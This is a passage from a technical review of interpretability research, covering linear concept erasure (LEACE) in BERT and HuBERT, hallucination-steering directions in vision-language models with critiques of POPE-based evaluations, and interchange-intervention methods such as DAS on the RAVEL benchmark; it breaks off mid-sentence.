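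Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for directions along which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. It computes the within-class covariance Σ_w and the covariance of the class averages Σ_b, and takes the eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b. In the example,

Σ_w = [[1, 1], [1, 2]],  Σ_b = [[1, 0], [0, 0]],

and the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is again (2, −1).

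Two other estimators don't account for the spread. One averages the activations in each class and takes the principal components of these averages, which gives (1, 0). The other computes the covariance between the activations and the labels, which is (1, 0) by assumption. With more classes, each class has a column of covariances proportional to the difference between the class's average and the overall average, and these columns span the subspace.

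LEACE also starts from the covariance with the labels, but it whitens the activations first. It then projects them orthogonally away from the whitened covariance and undoes the whitening. For a single label and centred activations, these steps reduce to

r(x) = x − c (cᵀΣ⁻¹x)/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

Here Σ⁻¹ = ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so cᵀΣ⁻¹x = (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 2/3. The formula subtracts their ratio, x₁ − x₂/2, from the first entry, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂/2, x₂).

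The ordinary orthogonal projection would map the activation to (0, x₂). Neither this result nor LEACE's has any covariance with the label, since both depend only on x₂, which had none. But the orthogonal edit changes the activation by x₁, with a mean square of 2, while LEACE changes it by x₁ − x₂/2, with a mean square of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. LEACE's change is smaller because it keeps x₂/2, the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂. LEACE moves points along (1, 0) onto the line through (1, 2). These directions meet at about 63 degrees, so the projection is oblique.

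The best direction for reading a concept is not necessarily the right one to remove. For example, removing the classifier's direction (2, −1) orthogonally leaves x₁ + 2x₂, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, so a new probe can still recover the label.

In the example, LEACE and the covariance method use the same subspace, the line along (1, 0), but LEACE assigns it x₁ − x₂/2 and the covariance method assigns it x₁. LEACE's amount is half the LDA reading, 2x₁ − x₂, so LEACE should generally match LDA on retention. Erasure leaves (x₂/2, x₂) with LEACE and (0, x₂) with the covariance method. Each can be computed from the other, so a newly trained linear probe finds the same information in both, and the two methods should generally match on leakage.

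The size of an edit matters when a network is already trained, because its weights can't adjust to the edit as a new probe's can. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

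### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues used a public collection of short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of 2 genders. BERT turned each biography into a single vector. The table gives retention and then leakage, in percent, for this experiment and for the speech experiment described below.

| Estimator | Gender (BERT) | Profession (BERT) | Phones (HuBERT) | Speakers (HuBERT) |
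|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Class averages | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Random subspace | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
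| *Best possible* | *99.1 / 53.5* | *74.7 / 30.0* | *87.8 / 7.8* | *79.9 / 2.7* |

The results agree well with the algebra. LEACE's retention is within 0.1 points of LDA's in every column, and its leakage is identical to the covariance method's.

Logistic regression and LEACE both found subspaces from which a probe could read gender almost perfectly. But a probe still reached 98.7% accuracy outside the logistic regression subspace, compared with 58.6% outside LEACE's. BERT's activations carry gender redundantly, so a probe can read gender well from several different subspaces, and its accuracy inside them doesn't show which one is the gender subspace. Many studies of how concepts are arranged in a network used estimators like logistic regression. If they report an angle between two concept subspaces, another equally accurate pair might give a different angle.

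When the researchers repeated the test on BERT models fine-tuned to predict professions, the information was so redundant that a random subspace with 28 directions gave 84.1% accuracy on profession, the same as the whole activation. High retention in this case is therefore not evidence that the directions were well chosen.

The gender subspaces also scored well on disentanglement. Inside them, a probe for profession did no better than guessing, with an error rate of 70.0%. Erasing them barely raised the error in predicting profession, from 25.3% on the whole activation to 25.5% for logistic regression and 26.5% for LEACE. Good scores were likely here, because a single dimension can hardly distinguish 28 professions, and removing one dimension out of hundreds seldom destroys much.

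Starting from profession gives different results. Erasing LEACE's profession subspace raised the error rate on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, so the two concepts overlap. Inside the profession subspace, the error rate on gender was 26.6% with LEACE, well below the 46.5% expected from guessing. With the covariance method it was 0.8%, although both methods use the same subspace and differ only in the angle of the projection. What a component contains therefore depends on what the projection discards as well as which subspace it keeps.

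### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

Speech is a natural test of disentanglement because different speakers make the same sounds. A phone is a single speech sound, such as the "b" in "bat". Earlier studies used the principal components of class averages to identify phone and speaker subspaces in several speech models, and found that the two were approximately orthogonal. They did not check how much phone information the speaker subspace contained.

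Naowarat and colleagues ran audiobook recordings through HuBERT and took activations from the eleventh of its twelve transformer layers. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probes on 40 other speakers. They used the same 39 phone classes for both groups.

LEACE isolated phones fairly well. Its phone subspace gave 82.6% accuracy on phones, close to the 87.8% for the whole activation. The error rate on speakers within the subspace was 94.3%, compared with 97.3% for guessing, and erasing the subspace raised the speaker error rate only from 20.1% to 21.2%. But leakage was 29.6%, far above the 7.8% expected from guessing.

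The speaker subspace computed from class averages is nearly orthogonal to the phone directions, but it still contains phone information. A probe identified most phones correctly inside this subspace, with an error rate of 38.7%, compared with 42.3% in a random subspace of the same size. Even a small overlap with the phone directions can be enough to identify phones if little else varies along those directions. LEACE uses almost the same subspace but accounts for the spread of the activations, and it raised the error rate to 88.3%, near the maximum of 92.2%.

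No method confined speaker identity to its subspace. LEACE had the highest retention, 48.9% compared with a possible 79.9%, but a probe outside its subspace still identified the speaker 54.4% of the time. Other layers were no better. Early layers had higher retention but also higher leakage.

LEACE's guarantee fails here because it applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. Averages for 40 speakers differ in at most 39 dimensions, and LEACE makes them equal in all of them. A new speaker's average can differ in a direction where the first 40 happened to agree. Fitting the eraser to the same speakers used for the probes reduced leakage to 2.7%, which is chance level. The phone result shows that new data can cause leakage even when the classes stay the same, because a phone's average in one group of voices is only an estimate of its average in another.

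More speakers should help, so the researchers refitted LEACE on 1,172 speakers and varied the size of the subspace. HuBERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so the last row covers the whole space. All figures are percentages, and phones are the second concept.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
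| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 768 | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |

Voices differ in many small ways, and each extra dimension captures a few more of them. It also captures some phone information, which is spread so widely that even 40 random directions hold a good deal of it. Adding dimensions therefore improves containment but lowers purity. The same redundancy keeps interference low for much longer. With 500 dimensions removed, the remaining 268 are still enough to identify phones with about 83% accuracy.

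This is a problem for any concept with an open-ended set of classes, such as faces or the world's languages. The labels cover only a sample of the classes, so the subspace may describe that sample more than the concept.

### Sounds before and after

A speech activation also has to keep information about neighbouring sounds separate. If the same direction meant "voiced" (the vocal cords vibrate, as in "b" but not "p") for the current sound and its neighbours, the activation would not show which of them was voiced. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) looks in HuBERT and two similar models for separate directions for each sound's position.

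They took the activation at the middle of each phone and subtracted the average for unvoiced phones from the average for voiced ones. They then computed the same difference with the activations grouped by whether the *previous* phone was voiced. They did this for eight features and five positions, from two phones back to two phones ahead. Vectors for different positions were nearly orthogonal, and the features had roughly the same pattern of similarities at each position.

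The cosines are modest evidence, because near-orthogonality is common in wide networks and the comparison group of features at the same position includes opposites such as "high" and "low" vowels, which were bound to have large cosines. The change in activations over time is better evidence. As a recording passes from an unvoiced phone to a voiced one, the activation stops matching the "next phone is voiced" vector and starts matching the "current phone is voiced" vector. On average, the curves for the two vectors crossed at the boundary marked by human annotators, although the models were never given such boundaries. Choi and colleagues did not erase or swap the components, so we don't know whether the models use them separately.

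### When concepts occur together

Leakage can also mislead when a subspace is correct. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two verbs and two axes, one for the verb and one for its number. Suppose 70% of occurrences are "go", always in the singular, and 30% are "walk", always in the plural. Erasing the number axis leaves the verb axis, which still reveals the number perfectly, so all 0.88 bits of information about number remain. Removing that information would require erasing the verb axis as well.

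They solve this by randomly pairing the concept component from one context with the rest of the activation from another, which breaks the correlation. The language model then predicts the next word, and they calculate how much information each part carries about that word's number. In the example, the verb axis now carries none, because the model can combine "go" with the plural. This counterfactual measure depends on the model's own predictions rather than on a probe, but it also relies on combinations that the model might never produce.

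The researchers applied it to LEACE subspaces for verb number in English, grammatical gender in French and opinions in restaurant reviews. On average, erasure removed 64% of the concept information, and the concept subspace alone carried 50% of it. Erasure preserved 83% of the other information about the next word. Although each subspace had only one dimension, on average it carried 23% as much of that other information as the whole activation, which suggests these concepts are closely tied to others.

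Guerner and colleagues also tried to control the output by replacing the number component with one taken from singular or plural contexts. For English verbs, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 then chose the requested form almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct one. The same intervention failed for French gender in a smaller model. Control over a concept evidently does not require a complete subspace, so successful control is not proof of one. (Other researchers train the subspace itself by swapping activations, as in the work on the RAVEL benchmark, but Naowarat and colleagues left such methods out because it was unclear how to apply them to BERT and HuBERT.)

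Correlation also puts a hard limit on erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube but only 11% of those without. A linear reading that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, regardless of the tube, would average 0.88 on images with a tube and 0.11 on those without, so it would contain information about the tube.

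When fitted to erase the tube, LEACE removes any such difference in averages. A linear probe can then read the lung diagnosis only if its output also depends on the tube in a way that cancels the difference, which makes the tube readable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that if two yes-or-no concepts are correlated, no edit can hide one from linear probes both overall and within each class of the other while keeping a linear signal for the other.

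They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Erasing the tube with LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, their strongest attacker still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. With a modified version of LEACE, which equalises averages only within each diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.865 for the lung probe and 0.767 for tube detection. This version leaves the tube predictable from the diagnosis, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the hospital wants to hide. A similar correlation may explain part of the overlap between profession and gender in BERT, since some professions in the biographies are mostly male or mostly female.

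### Beyond linear probes

A nonlinear probe can separate two classes even when their averages are equal. For example, if one class sits at −1 and +1 in equal numbers and the other sits at 0, both average 0, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced linear accuracy on their word vectors to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered the gender label with 85.0% accuracy.

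He and colleagues also found a wide gap between linear probes and small neural networks in tests on celebrity photographs, using four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new faces, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554, while small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. Later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they might still use a concept that no linear probe can find.

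Training a representation against an opposing classifier, as the work on hallucination directions also does, does not reliably remove an attribute either. Ravfogel and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a new classifier with the same design often recovered the attribute. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general solution exists without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, they note, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and finding it to remove it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

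## Hallucination directions in vision-language models

A large vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes a reply. It hallucinates when the reply conflicts with the image, for example by mentioning a chair that isn't there. Two methods from 2026 try to reduce hallucination by splitting activations, while the model runs, into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder orthogonal to it. Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement treats the part along the direction as hallucination and protects the remainder. Dynamic Contextual Orthogonalization, tested on text-only models, does the opposite, protecting the part along the direction and treating the remainder as possible noise.

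### A direction learned from wrong answers

In *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ask the model questions such as "Is there a chair in this image?". For each question, they record the activation x at the last token of one layer, the 24th in the main experiments. The label y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it answers incorrectly.

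The method then learns a unit vector v and splits x into the projection (xᵀv)v and the residual x − (xᵀv)v. The paper states that "orthogonality alone doesn't ensure semantic disentanglement" and that supervised training objectives give the two parts their roles.

Two small neural networks supply those objectives. A classifier predicts y from the projection, and an adversary predicts y from the residual component. If L_cls and L_adv are their prediction errors, training solves

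min over v and the classifier, max over the adversary, of L_cls − λL_adv,

where λ is the adversary's weight. The minus sign means that the adversary maximises this expression by predicting well, while v minimises it by making the adversary predict badly. So v should collect the information about correctness and leave little of it in the residual component.

Standard training only minimises a loss, so Cheng and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the residual component and the adversary. The layer passes the activation forward unchanged. During the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient (which determines how each parameter changes) by −λ before it reaches v. A single minimisation then improves both networks while moving v in the direction that increases the adversary's loss.

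The direction v that makes the classifier most accurate can differ from the one that makes the adversary least accurate. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the class averages were (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If both classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance and v lies along (2, −1), the best classifier is right 92% of the time and the best adversary 61%. With v = (1, 0), the classifier drops to 84% and the adversary to 50%, which is chance. The value of λ determines the balance between keeping the classifier accurate and making the adversary inaccurate.

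Here (1, 0) is also the direction of the difference between the class averages. By the theorem in *LEACE*, when there are two classes, removing that direction defeats every linear adversary on the training data. Training with a linear adversary and a large λ would therefore find the same direction as simply subtracting one class average from the other. Cheng and colleagues use a nonlinear adversary, so their result can differ, and there may be no single direction whose removal defeats that adversary.

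### Steering and contrastive decoding

Once v is fixed, the method edits the activation z at the chosen layer as the model answers:

z⁺ = z − γ(zᵀv)v.

A strength γ of 1 removes the component of z along v. A strength of 2 reverses that component, which reflects z without changing its length. For z = (2, 1, 2) and v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), strengths of 1 and 2 give (2, −0.32, 0.24) and (2, −1.64, −1.52). Strengths between 1 and 2 worked best, and a strength of 5 greatly reduced accuracy.

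The edit applies whether or not the answer was going to be wrong. Because the classifier learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones, the projection can contain evidence of either, and an edit with a strength of 1 removes both kinds.

The full method also amplifies the component, giving z⁻ = z + γ(zᵀv)v. It runs the model from both edited activations and combines the logits, the scores that determine the next-token probabilities:

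final logits = (1 + β)·logits from z⁺ − β·logits from z⁻.

Cheng and colleagues use contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of a run meant to be more prone to error. A common earlier version produces that run by adding noise to the image. Cheng and colleagues report that their two runs take 2.2 to 2.3 times as long as the unmodified model, compared with 1.1 times for removing the component.

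If everything after the edited layer were linear, the contrast would equal a single edit of strength γ(1 + 2β). With γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the strength is 2, which is the reflection. Real layers are nonlinear, so this is only a rough guide, but part of the benefit of contrastive decoding may come from making a stronger edit in the same direction.

### Accuracy on POPE

The main test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) explains that the usual version takes 500 images from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. It has three variants of 3,000 questions each, and the right answer is "yes" for half of the questions. The other half ask about objects that are absent from the photograph, and the variants differ in how they choose these objects: at random, by how common they are in the collection, or by how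 often they appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

The table gives accuracy in percent for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Unmodified | Mean-difference baseline | Learned direction, removal only | Learned direction, contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.0 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| InternVL3 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 91.4 |

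The mean-difference baseline comes from *Activation Steering Decoding* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025). This baseline includes contrastive decoding, so the fair comparison is with the last column, which also uses it. There, the learned direction leads by 2.6, 3.1 and 6.0 points. Without contrastive decoding, the learned direction still leads the baseline by 0.7 to 3.2 points.

The training data may explain some of this lead. Su and colleagues had each model describe 1,000 images. If a sentence mentioned an object missing from the annotations, they marked all of its tokens as hallucinated. Their steering vector is the difference between the average activations of marked and unmarked tokens. Cheng and colleagues learned v from 80% of the POPE questions and tested it on the other 20%. They don't say whether they also refitted the baseline on POPE. If they didn't, their direction had the advantage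 of being learned from the same kind of question as the test.

The test questions may also be similar to the training questions. POPE has six questions about each photograph, so if the questions were split at random, nearly every test photograph would also appear in the training data.

Errors in POPE's labels limit what a high score can show. Neuhaus and Hein relabelled the images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. They judged another 13.8% of the "yes" labels and 4.3% of the "no" labels ambiguous. A model that always answered correctly would therefore score at most about 94.5%, even if it matched POPE on every ambiguous case. Qwen2.5-VL scored 94.6% with the learned direction. Since v was learned from these same labels, it may reflect some of the annotators' habits along with any real improvement in accuracy.

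### Hallucinated objects and missed objects

Cheng and colleagues justify their labels by arguing that wrong answers to such questions are mostly hallucinations. Data from Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, suggest that most of LLaVA-1.5's errors are instead failures to report objects that are present. They ran the model on all 9,000 POPE questions, half of them about objects that the annotations list as present. It missed the object in 1,047 of those 4,500 questions and answered "yes" about an absent object in 257 of the rest.

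By this count, four-fifths of LLaVA's wrong answers were missed objects, and some of those "misses" must be correct answers to mislabelled questions. A direction that separates its correct answers from its wrong ones therefore mostly reflects failures to report an object, which is nearly the opposite of hallucinating one.

The same counts imply that 93% of the model's "yes" answers and 80% of its "no" answers were right. A direction that encoded only whether the model was about to answer "yes" or "no" would therefore partly predict the label. Weakening that direction could raise accuracy by changing "no" answers to "yes", without improving the model's recognition of what is in the image.

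Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that earlier forms of contrastive decoding improved POPE scores in this way. On the MSCOCO questions with randomly chosen absent objects, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. Contrastive decoding with a noisy image raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set of questions about other images, the model already said "yes" too often. The same method made it say "yes" even more often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. On the first set, simply forcing a "yes" whenever the two answers were nearly tied reached 89.6%, better than contrastive decoding.

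Bendre and colleagues tested whether contrastive decoding affects hallucinated answers differently from correct ones. For each "yes" answer from LLaVA-1.5, they measured how much it changed the score of "yes" relative to "no". With the noisy-image method, this change separated hallucinated answers from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.523, close to chance, and it moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". Yet linear probes could detect whether the object was present by the eighth layer. Adding the same constant to the "yes" score for every question raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tested.

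They didn't test the learned direction, but its 6.4-point gain for LLaVA-1.5 is far larger than the 1.4 points from the best constant, so a uniform shift towards "yes" can't explain all of it. Cheng and colleagues don't report the share of "yes" answers before and after steering, which would show how much of the gain the shift explains. They describe a case where steering made the model notice a half-hidden chair, as evidence that the method doesn't simply favour "no", but for LLaVA the bias to rule out is towards "yes".

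Yin and colleagues also criticize the plausibility constraint that usually accompanies contrastive decoding. The constraint excludes any token whose original probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. In their example, a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 9.12%, so "yes" is excluded and random sampling always returns "no". Much of the reported benefit came from this switch to the most likely answer. The criticism applies less to the learned direction, because Cheng and colleagues let unlikely tokens keep their scores from z⁺. Removing the direction without contrastive decoding also gained 3.5 to 4.5 points.

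Free captions avoid the yes-or-no problem and give more direct evidence about hallucination. The share of captions mentioning at least one absent object fell from 15.3% to 13.3% for LLaVA-1.5, from 8.4% to 5.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 6.9% to 5.6% for InternVL3. A model can also lower this share by mentioning fewer objects, which Cheng and colleagues do not report checking. Su and colleagues did check this for their own method and found that the share of real objects mentioned barely changed, from 82.8% to 82.0%.

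### Testing the claim about supervision

Any direction splits a representation into orthogonal parts, but experiments can test whether supervision gives those parts their roles. In the paper's closest experiment to such a test, Cheng and colleagues set λ to zero, so that the adversary no longer affects v, and report clearly lower POPE accuracy.

The paper is less consistent about the effect on general ability. The main text reports a decline, while the appendix describes the scores as still high. On MMStar, a test of general visual understanding, Qwen2.5-VL scored 58.9 unmodified, 63.0 with the full method and about 59.2 without the adversary.

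The classifier still learns from the labels when λ is zero, so the experiment measures what the adversary adds to supervision. The paper neither trains v on shuffled labels nor steers with a direction chosen without labels, such as the first principal component of the activations, either of which could measure what supervision adds.

The paper also doesn't report, in the main text or the appendix, how well the adversary or a new probe can predict correctness from the residual component, so the leakage is unknown. For LLaVA-1.5, the baseline would be about 84.5%, the accuracy of always guessing that the answer was correct. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't guarantee that the residual component is independent of the label.

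An adversary's failure at the end of training is weak evidence that the information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while using gradient reversal to hide the author's race, which they inferred from dialect and location. The adversary's accuracy dropped to 49.0%, about chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets that neither the network nor the new classifier had seen, its accuracy was 59.7%.

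Without an adversary, a classifier reached 64.5%, so the adversarial training did remove some of the information. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once helped somewhat, but none removed all of it. One likely reason is that the adversary is trained on a representation that keeps changing, whereas the later classifier is trained on a fixed one.

In that experiment, gradient reversal could change the whole network that produced the representation, but in the hallucination method it can only rotate v, and removing v eliminates only one dimension out of thousands. Removing a single logistic-regression direction in the BERT experiments left gender almost fully readable, so much of the information about correctness probably remains in the residual component.

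### One bias or several

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the method captures "a universal bias" rather than quirks of one dataset, partly because a direction learned on one POPE variant also works on the others. This is only a modest test, because the variants share the same 500 photographs and the same questions whose correct answer is "yes".

Results outside POPE are more impressive. With the direction learned on POPE, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 16.8 to 27.2 on OCRBench-v2, which tests reading text in images, and from 34.5 to 38.3 on MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects. The direction evidently helps with more than questions about objects. It is less clear that "hallucination" is the right name for it, since misreading text has little in common with reporting an object that isn't in the image.

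Cheng and colleagues also used AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, to learn separate directions from questions about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to one another. Each direction helped most with its own kind of error and generally did little for the others. The researchers conclude that the kinds of hallucination are geometrically distinct, which is hard to reconcile with a single universal direction.

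However, the AMBER result is the paper's best evidence that supervision determines each part's role. With the same split and training procedure, changing only the labelled questions produced directions that corrected different errors.

Other researchers also use more than one direction. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* that steering vectors for truthfulness vary significantly with the subject matter. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) compares activations for truthful and hallucinated captions, sorts them into clusters, and computes a separate subspace for each cluster. Without the clustering, the most common type of error could dominate a single subspace and hide rarer ones.

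*HulluEdit* (2026) splits a representation into three parts instead of two. It first defines a subspace for visual evidence. It then removes whatever lies in that subspace from cached text activations and uses the main directions of what is left as a subspace for misleading language habits. Everything outside both subspaces is the residual component. The two subspaces are orthogonal, so weakening the language part can't alter the visual part at that layer. But because the visual subspace is defined first, any part of a misleading habit that lies in it counts as visual evidence, and the edit can't weaken it.

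### Treating the orthogonal part as noise

In *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model hallucinates when some of its attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, add components orthogonal to the context. Their method, Dynamic Contextual Orthogonalization, is meant to weaken those components. They use no labels marking answers as correct or wrong.

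The context vector c is the residual stream as it enters a layer, normalised and scaled to length one. It is different at every layer and token. The method splits the output o of each attention head into (o·c)c and an orthogonal remainder, and calculates ρ, the length of the remainder divided by the length of o. It then compares each head's ρ with the average for the layer, in units of standard deviation, to get a score s. The remainder is multiplied by

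1/(1 + exp(β(s − τ))),

where τ is a threshold and β (unrelated to the contrastive weight above) sets how sharply the suppression begins. Heads well below the threshold keep almost all of their output, while heads far above it keep little beyond the part along c.

"Noise" is an odd name for this remainder, because it is nearly everything a head contributes. Activations in Llama-3-8B, the smaller of the two models tested, have 4,096 entries, so a head output in a random direction would typically have a ρ of 0.9999. Even an output whose cosine with c is 0.3 has a ρ of 0.95.

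The protected part also can't add much information. Ignoring any learned weights in the normalisation, c points along the residual stream, so adding a multiple of c only changes the stream's length, and the next layer's normalisation largely undoes that change. New information, true or false, therefore has to come from the orthogonal part.

The more defensible version of the hypothesis is that heads with unusually high ρ cause hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which such heads form a long tail, but the diagram is schematic. Since ρ can't exceed 1 and random outputs already have a ρ very close to 1, there may be little room for a tail at the high end.

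The results are mixed. These are percentages for Llama-3-70B, the larger model.

| Test | Unmodified | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.5 | 85.8 |
| Answering from a supplied passage (NQ-Open) | 71.1 | 79.5 |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts known facts (NQ-Swap) | 76.1 | 75.3 |
| Answering trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Choosing truth over common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 49.6 | 48.2 |
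| Factual consistency of summaries (XSum, FactKB score) | 61.3 | 60.9 |

The two largest gains, about 8 points each, are in answering from a supplied passage and in following instructions, but instruction following isn't a measure of hallucination. Accuracy fell slightly on NQ-Swap, which is probably the most direct test of the idea because the model must follow the context when it contradicts the model's memory. The smaller model improved more, from 60.6% to 63.0% on NQ-Swap and from 47.6% to 56.7% on summary consistency. A form of contrastive decoding that compares runs with and without the passage reached 84.7% on NQ-Swap.

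Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the threshold and sharpness for each task, with stricter settings for NQ-Swap and looser ones for multi-step reasoning. The settings therefore reflected some human knowledge of when to trust the context, even though the split itself used no labels.

They examine the mechanism most closely in one example, which uses a text about a phone launch by the fictitious "Banana Inc." The unmodified model wrote about Apple and the iPhone, while the edited model kept to the text. They attribute the error to heads whose orthogonal parts are outliers, but give no measurements from those heads. They also do not compare ρ between correct and hallucinated answers, or suppress the same number of randomly chosen heads as a control. The benchmark gains suggest that weakening some heads can help, but without these comparisons there is little reason to think that orthogonality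 to the context identifies the heads responsible for hallucination.

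## Facts about cities and people in the RAVEL benchmark

A language model that encodes which continent Paris is on usually also encodes its country, language and time zone. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether one can change one of these attributes inside the model without changing the others. Their benchmark scores a subspace using interchange interventions, the swapping test described earlier. Some of the methods they compare also use such swaps to choose the subspace's directions.

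RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type. Huang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and kept the entities and prompts on which it was most accurate. Its accuracy on these was 94–97%.

### Learning a rotation from swaps

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced the central method, distributed alignment search (DAS). The analyst starts with a causal hypothesis, a small program whose variables the network might represent. For each variable, DAS searches for a subspace that plays the same causal role.

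Their simplest example is a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q,  h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The hypothesis is that the network stores p and q separately and then combines them. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, giving the base the source's value of p should change the answer to "true". But replacing h₁ with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are exactly p and q. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value and then reapplying the rotation gives "true", as predicted.

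In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it by gradient descent. The columns of U span the target subspace, and the swap is UUᵀs + (I − UUᵀ)h, as before. The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the answer the hypothesis predicts. Training changes only U, with the model's weights fixed. The analyst sets the number of dimensions by hand, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that too.

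Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found subspaces for whether each pair matches, with 100% interchange accuracy, meaning that every swap produced the predicted output. Alignments with individual neurons reached at most 73%.

They also ran two checks, which showed that a successful swap does not prove the model stores the variable being tested. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a perfect subspace for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this subspace split almost perfectly into two smaller ones that held the identities of the two words, so the model had apparently stored the words rather than the relation. The other check used untrained networks with random weights. DAS failed on small ones, but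 interchange accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far wider than the input, because with enough directions to search, some will produce the desired output by chance.

### Paris and Tokyo

Suppose the attribute is the continent, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". We run the model on both and record its residual stream at the last token of each city's name. For cities, Huang and colleagues recorded it at the 16th of 32 layers. We then replace the Paris activation's component in the chosen subspace with Tokyo's and let the model finish the base prompt. If the subspace encodes the continent, the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".

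Next we make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French". If it answers "Japanese", the subspace also encodes the language. In both prompts the model reads "Paris" before the question, so the activation for "Paris" cannot depend on which attribute the prompt asks about.

The benchmark turns these two requirements into scores:

- The cause score is the share of swaps after which the target attribute has the source's value.
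- The isolation score is the share of swaps after which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes.
- The combined score is the average of the two.

Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause score. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version whose loss is

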